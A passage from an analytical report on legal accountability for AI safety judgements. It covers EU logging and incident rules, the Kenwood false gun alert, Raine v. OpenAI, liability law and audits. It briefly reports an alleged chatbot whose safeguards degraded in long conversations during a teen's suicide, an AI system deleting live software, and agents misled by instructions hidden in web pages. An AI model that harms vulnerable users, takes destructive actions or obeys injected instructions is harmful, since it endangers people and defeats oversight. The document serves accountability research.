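The test also depends on whether a clinician can check the recommendation, which doesn't require a faithful explanation. If a model recommends a drug and displays a guideline that supports it, the doctor can read the guideline and agree, even if the guideline played no part in the model's calculation. This is a sensible aim as long as doctors do check, but the trial by Spitzer and colleagues suggests that many do not.

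### Recorders in cars

UN vehicle rules require two kinds of recorder. One, the event data recorder covered by UN Regulation No. 160, stores data such as speed, braking and steering from about the last five seconds before a crash. The EU has required event data recorders in all new cars since July 2024.

The second recorder, called a data storage system for automated driving, is for cars that drive themselves. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, requires it in cars with systems that keep them in their lane on motorways and similar roads without the driver's constant attention. The recorder logs when the driving system switched on or off, asked the driver to take over, began an emergency manoeuvre, or detected a collision or a serious failure. Each entry has a date and time, a reason code where relevant, and a way to identify the software version. In January 2026 a UN working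 party approved the draft of a broader regulation on automated driving, which also provides for such a recorder.

These records are good evidence of whether the person or the system was driving, which matters a great deal in court, but they are much less useful for explaining a planned path. Neither regulation requires the car to store its camera images, the path it rejected or any text a driving model generated. An investigator who wanted to edit the images and rerun the model would depend on what the manufacturer chose to keep.

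### Standards for logs

Because Article 12 names so few fields, technical standards will largely determine what an AI log contains. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, have been working on prEN ISO/IEC 24970, which covers AI system logging, and prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight.

A company that follows a harmonised standard can presume that it complies with the matching parts of the Act, but only once the EU's *Official Journal* has published a reference to the standard. Günther and colleagues report that the harmonised standards for high-risk systems were still in development in October 2026. Until they are ready, a provider must decide for itself which events are relevant and defend that choice to a regulator.

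This gives the people who write the standards considerable influence. A required field for the model version would make many decisions traceable, but a standard that required only "system events" would not close the gap in Article 12.

### The law at the kerb

The accident at the crossing happened on 14 October 2026, before the high-risk rules began to apply. The table also does not account for that date, and shows whether each law would cover the assistant in principle.

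| Law | Does it cover the "yes"? | What the injured person could get |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk rules | Probably not | No explanation under Article 86 |
| GDPR, automated decisions | Probably not, because the assistant advised and the user decided | No explanation, but a copy of any personal data that the company still holds |
| Digital Services Act | No, because nobody restricted any content | Nothing |
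| FDA test | No, because the user is not a clinician | Nothing |
| UN vehicle rules | Not the phone, but perhaps the car | Evidence of the car's speed and braking, through an investigation |

The assistant would probably not be high-risk under the AI Act. The amended Act counts a system as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, as the assistant's failure did. But a safety component must also belong to a product covered by Annex I or to critical infrastructure. An app that advises one pedestrian does not run road traffic, so it is not part of critical infrastructure. It might be a medical device if the provider sells it as an aid for people with poor sight, since EU device law includes products that compensate for a disability. Even then, it would probably be in the lowest risk class, which needs no outside assessment, and so would not be high-risk. The provider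 would still have to make clear to users that they are dealing with an AI system, a duty that has applied since 2 August 2026.

The most useful right in this case is probably the ordinary right of access to personal data. If the company stored the question, the answer, the time and the photograph under the user's account, the user can ask for copies, which would help establish what happened. This right doesn't require the company to have stored the photograph or to explain the answer.

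### An account of the procedure or of the computation?

None of these laws gives the affected person a right to a faithful account of the model's computation. Article 86 requires an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The GDPR requires the procedure and principles, and the Digital Services Act requires facts and grounds. The FDA's test requires a basis that a clinician can review, and the vehicle rules require a list of events.

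The amended AI Act also lets the EU's AI Office order companies to provide access to their systems and "explanations relating to" them, and to keep relevant data. This power covers only some systems, mainly those where one company developed both a general-purpose model and the product built on it. A company can be fined for giving the Office incorrect or misleading information, so it would risk a fine if it presented a model's stated reasons as the cause of the model's verdict. But the Office can't order a company to produce an explanation that nobody knows how to obtain.

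There is a good argument for leaving the duty at an account of the procedure, which a company can give truthfully and a court can check. A right to an explanation of the full computation would currently amount to a ban on most of these models, or would encourage companies to supply convincing text and call it a faithful account of that computation.

Phrases such as "main elements of the decision" are a weakness because a hospital could paste the triage model's stated reasons into its letter to a patient and present them as the main elements. The letter would look complete, and the patient would have no way to tell that a referral note had influenced the verdict. The law could feasibly prevent this by requiring deployers to state where each reason came from and whether anyone had tested it. The hospital would then have to write, for example, that a nurse set the priority after seeing the model's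 label, that the model generated the reasons, and that nobody has checked whether those reasons affected the decision.

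## After a wrong judgement, who reports, who investigates and who answers?

When a wrong judgement hurts someone, it matters who learns of it, who can get the evidence and who can impose consequences. Two American cases from 2025 differed greatly on these points.

### The gun alert that reviewers cancelled

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He told The Baltimore Banner that he had finished a bag of Doritos and put the empty bag in his pocket. Minutes later, police officers pointed their guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him, and found only the bag.

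The school's cameras feed a commercial weapon detector called Omnilert. It searches video frames for people and for nearby objects that look like guns, so it is an image detector rather than a language model, and it produces an alert instead of written reasons. The timeline comes from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025):

- 7:04 p.m.: Omnilert issued the alert.
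- 7:05 to 7:06: the district's director of school safety, a safety manager and a facilitator from the police department reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
- 7:17: the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours.
- 7:23: the first officer arrived.

The human review worked. Three people dismissed the false alarm within about two minutes, but armed police still arrived 17 minutes after the cancellation.

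Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated after several complaints and reported in November 2025. According to The Baltimore Banner, the principal had followed a link in a text message, paused the video and enlarged the image. The principal noticed the cancellation only after trying to reach safety staff and speaking to the police, who had by then cleared the school grounds. Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and hold training twice a year.

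A company spokesperson and the inspector general gave conflicting explanations of why the detector raised the alarm. The spokesperson said that the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image made the bag look like a gun. The inspector general concluded that the position and angle of the student's hand, not the bag, had set off the alert. An engineer with the stored frame and the same version of the detector could test both explanations by editing out the bag, then changing the hand, and seeing which edit stops the alert.

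The inspector general also found no bias, because the software considers moving objects and not a person's race or gender. Allen's grandfather still believes race played a part, since Allen is Black. The inspector general's reason is weak, because a detector can make more errors with one group even if race is not an input. Settling the question would require comparing false alarms across groups of students.

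District staff told investigators that principals had received training in person, but the investigators could not verify this because nobody supplied attendance logs. The investigators also found that Omnilert had sent thousands of alerts since 2023, and that fewer than 1% of them required a call to the police. An alert alone was therefore weak evidence of a gun, and a principal would need to know that before deciding whether to act on the alert.

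In Bovens's terms, the district was the actor and the inspector general was the forum. The inspector general questioned the district, judged its procedures and required a written reply by 9 January. The district accepted the recommendations and retrained its staff. Its $2.6 million contract with Omnilert runs until 2027.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. According to ThePrint, their claims are wrongful death, product liability and negligence.

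The family's lawyers rely heavily on safety judgements by OpenAI's own software. In the *First Amended Complaint* they allege that its moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with scores above 50% and 23 above 90%. The flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. The last photograph he uploaded, which showed preparations for suicide, allegedly scored 0% for self-harm risk. They also allege that OpenAI could have ended these conversations, just as it blocked requests for copyrighted text, but chose not to.

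If these figures are right, the system failed in two ways. It detected danger in hundreds of messages but no one acted on it, and it missed the danger in a photograph even though earlier messages had made the photograph's meaning clear.

But a court would first have to know where each score came from. The lawyers present the flags as records that OpenAI's systems made at the time. They attribute the 0% to the Moderation API, a classifier that outside developers can also run. A score calculated later, perhaps with a newer version, would not prove what the company's systems registered while Adam was alive. The original logs, with times and version numbers, could show where each score came from.

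In the complaint, the family's lawyers also say that GPT-4o, the model Adam used, had a perfect score for handling requests for self-harm instructions when OpenAI tested it with single questions, but scored 73.5% when OpenAI tested whole conversations. On the day the family sued, OpenAI publicly acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The admission was about the product in general and doesn't establish what caused Adam's death.

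OpenAI denies responsibility. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argued in its court filing that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described risk factors from years before he used it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that need more context. The company filed the transcripts under seal, and by December the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that OpenAI was blaming everyone else, including Adam for breaking its terms of use. The counts of flags and referrals to help could both be correct, but neither shows whether ChatGPT caused Adam's death.

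No court has yet decided whether ChatGPT caused the death. On 3 February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) joined the case with 11 others, over the family's opposition, and paused all of them until a trial judge took over. By late July there were about two dozen such suits, and lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). In August the judge, Ethan Schulman, appointed lead lawyers for the plaintiffs (MLex, 2026, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*).

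*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four more private suits that may join them, and separate suits that eight state attorneys general filed on 14 October. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims. This may be easier to prove than the cause of one death, because a court can compare a company's public statements with its internal test results without knowing why the model wrote a particular sentence.

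In the meantime, OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced a feature that lets adult users name a trusted contact.

The Kenwood case produced official findings within weeks, and the consequences were mild. The Raine case could have much heavier consequences, but it has produced no findings after 15 months.

### Who has to report?

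Allen's family spoke to journalists, and Adam's parents searched his devices after his death. Neither case became public through an AI incident report. Several reporting channels now exist or are due to start, but they cover different events and collect different information.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the national authority in the country where they happened. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. The word "indirectly" matters for safety judgements because harm often happens after someone, such as a nurse or a pedestrian, acts on the model's verdict.

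The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The latest dates run from when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident:

- 15 days in most cases
- 10 days if someone has died
- 2 days for a widespread infringement or for serious disruption of critical infrastructure

The provider may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later search for the causes. This rule is valuable for models that companies replace every few weeks. In September 2025 the European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template.

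However, the article depends on the high-risk rules, so it will rarely apply before December 2027. Medical devices mostly stay under their own reporting rules. Separately, Article 55 already requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

Since 2021, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required crash reports for self-driving systems and for driver-assistance systems that control steering and speed together. Under the version of its order that took effect in June 2025, companies have five days to report a crash if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, hit a pedestrian or cyclist, or set off an airbag. The report form has a field for the software version, but a company can ask NHTSA to keep that confidential.

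The other two channels are voluntary. In February 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework so that countries can compare incidents. Its 29 criteria cover the harm, the people affected, the data, the model and its task. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, usually based on news reports, and its editors review them.

| Channel | Who files | What triggers a report | Model version required? | Input required? | Stated reasons required? |
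|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Serious incident with an established or reasonably likely causal link | Not specified in the article | Not specified | Not specified |
| NHTSA crash order | Manufacturers and operators named in the order | Crash of a listed type with the system recently on | Yes, though it may stay confidential | No camera images | No |
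| OECD framework | Anyone who adopts it | AI incident or hazard | No, because use is voluntary | No | No |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone | Harm or near-harm linked to AI | No | No | No |

The accident at the kerb would probably not have to be reported through any of the compulsory channels. The crossing assistant is probably not high-risk, so Article 73 would not apply, and the crash order does not apply because an ordinary car hit the user. Even if the assistant were high-risk, Article 73 would leave much of the decision to report to the provider, which would have to judge whether its own product was a likely cause.

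### What an investigator needs

A report tells an authority that something happened, and the evidence for finding the cause can come later. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, work out what that evidence should include for agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser. They divide possible causes into three kinds:

- system factors, such as what was in the training data
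- contextual factors, such as malicious instructions hidden in a web page
- cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding the user's request

To tell these apart, an investigator needs the activity logs, the system's documentation, access to the system, and information about its tools. Public databases lack much of this because prompts, browsing histories and chains of thought can be sensitive. Ezell and colleagues therefore separate what an incident report should contain from what developers and deployers should keep and give to investigators on request. The same separation seems right for safety judgements. A two-page report can reach an authority within days, while the photograph and the full decision record stay protected until someone with a legal right to them asks.

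That file should include the model's chain of thought, but only as a lead for investigators, since a chain of thought often omits factors that influenced the output. The file also has to cover the systems and people around the model. At Kenwood, even a perfect log of the detector would not have recorded how the cancellation appeared on the principal's phone.

Road accidents offer the best example of what a proper investigator can do. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Using the car's data, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) established that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB looks for causes and does not assign liability, and US law bars people from using its reports as evidence in damages suits. No comparable US body investigates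 chatbots or weapon detectors, so the Raines depend on their own lawyers to obtain the evidence.

### Why responsibility scatters

Nissenbaum (1996), in *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, identified four obstacles to holding anyone to account for harm caused by computers. One is the problem of many hands, which Bovens also describes. The other three are that developers treat bugs as unavoidable, people blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of software while rejecting liability for it.

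Kenwood is a clear case of many hands, because a boy eating crisps ended up in handcuffs and almost everyone involved can defend their own step. School officials maintained that Omnilert had worked as intended, since it is meant to pass suspicious images to people. The reviewers cancelled the alert. The principal was worried about a gun, the school's officer passed the concern on, and the officers who came were responding to a report of an armed person.

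*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) makes the more radical argument that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some harms caused by machines that learn. We hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they could know and control what it would do. But a learning machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned, which neither its makers nor its users can fully predict. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm they cause.

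Somebody can be responsible for an error that nobody could predict. The provider of the crossing assistant could not have predicted that this photograph would produce a "yes", but it could easily have predicted that the model would miss some red lights, and a named manager released it without night tests. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) makes a similar point about an AI system that deletes a company's live software. Somebody gave the system permission to delete things, somebody designed its training and somebody authorised its use, and explaining the loss by the system's "autonomy" hides those choices.

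Medsker and Virmani still think that responsibility can disappear in practice, because causes are spread over many actors, systems act faster than people can intervene, and legal norms have gaps. But speed can't explain either case here, because the police arrived 17 minutes after the cancellation at Kenwood, and the alleged flags in the Raine case accumulated over months.

Other philosophers dispute that there is a single responsibility gap. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes gaps in blame, moral accountability, public accountability and the active duty to prevent harm, which have different causes and remedies. *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (Tigard, 2021) argues that we can demand answers and changes even where blame would be unfair. Matthias may therefore be right about blame for some individual verdicts, but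 a forum needs only someone who can explain the decision to release the system and who can face consequences.

A forum can also blame the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for an automated system's failure falls on a nearby human who had little control over it. That person shields the technology and its maker from blame, much as a car's crumple zone shields the people inside from impact. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The safety driver, who had been looking away from the road, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She failed at her job, but the NTSB also faulted Uber for doing too little to counter the inattention that automation encourages.

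The principal at Kenwood could easily have become another crumple zone, blamed for missing the message. The inspector general avoided this by noting that zooming in on the image could make a user overlook the cancellation, a fault in how the alert reached people.

### The duty and the evidence are in different places

In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, an analysis published in November by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Jankov and Piernot (2026) argue that EU law is getting better at identifying who bears a duty. But the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so.

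Jankov and Piernot point out that a business that connects its software to an AI service often logs the inputs and outputs, but not the model version, prompt, retrieved documents, settings or thresholds.

In the crossing case, the charity deals with the injured user and would get the first complaint. It has the user's account of the accident and perhaps a copy of the answer. The provider has the hidden instructions and the settings, and only the maker of the VLM can say what changed in the weights. The charity can secure some of the missing evidence in advance through a contract that requires the provider to keep full decision records and hand them over after an accident. A small charity may not have the bargaining power to get this clause, which is a good reason for the law to require the same of providers.

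### Liability and disclosure of evidence

The EU's new Product Liability Directive partly addresses this. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly counts software as a product. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the company was careless.

For an opaque model, even that could be impossible, so the directive helps the claimant in several ways:

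1. Once the claimant has presented enough to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. It can protect trade secrets while doing so.
2. If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.
3. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court can presume it.

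The company can rebut each presumption. According to a recital, the claimant can show that proof is too difficult without explaining how an AI system works. The directive therefore lets a court decide who must pay even when nobody can say why the model answered "yes". It also gives companies a strong reason to keep good records, since a provider that has deleted the photograph and the settings will find it hard to rebut the presumptions.

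The maker of a defective component can also be liable, and that could include the company that trained the VLM. Neither company can rely on terms of use to exclude its liability to the injured person, although a court may reduce the damages if that person was careless. The charity is not a manufacturer, so a claim against it would normally need proof of fault.

None of this would help the person at the kerb, because version 4.2 reached users in September 2026. The 1985 directive would apply instead, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether it covers software on its own. The Commission has withdrawn a planned AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to get evidence about high-risk systems in claims based on fault.

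In the US, both sides in a civil suit can demand relevant documents from each other. These can reveal much more than an incident report, but the process is slow, and the coordination order of February 2026 stopped new motions about disclosure until the cases had a judge. The plaintiffs also have to apply old law to a new product. In Raine, they argue that ChatGPT is a defective product that failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

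Since January 2026, California law has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. This closes one version of the responsibility gap, but defendants can still argue, as OpenAI does, that the system did not cause the harm.

Courts can also act before they decide who is liable. In April 2026 a judge in San Francisco ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account suspended until a further hearing, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

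### What an audit can force

Regulators and plaintiffs often ask for external audits. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, warns that an audit produces information but does not guarantee accountability, because a forum still has to understand and use the results. If the product team does the work itself, he suggests calling it an evaluation rather than an audit.

An outside auditor can query any public model without permission and publish the results, which may embarrass a company into fixing a fault. The auditor can't demand weights, training data or the logs of one conversation unless a contract or a law allows it, and also needs an invitation or a legal right to test a system before its release. Diakopoulos notes that when one company builds on another's model, as the provider of the crossing assistant did, the auditor may need access to both.

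The legal backing for investigations varies. The AI Act lets national authorities obtain the documentation and data of high-risk systems, and the source code if other checks prove insufficient. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must pay for an independent audit every year. If the result is not fully positive, the platform has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or justify not doing so, but the auditor cannot force it to adopt them.

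A court can go further, and the Raines have asked for an order requiring quarterly audits of OpenAI by an independent monitor, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Parents of 16-year-old sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT advised on teen's suicide*. If the court granted the order, the monitor could check whether repeated self-harm flags now lead to any action, and OpenAI would risk penalties for contempt of court for refusing to cooperate. The audits would not establish what caused Adam's death, because that requires the original logs and evidence about his life away from ChatGPT.
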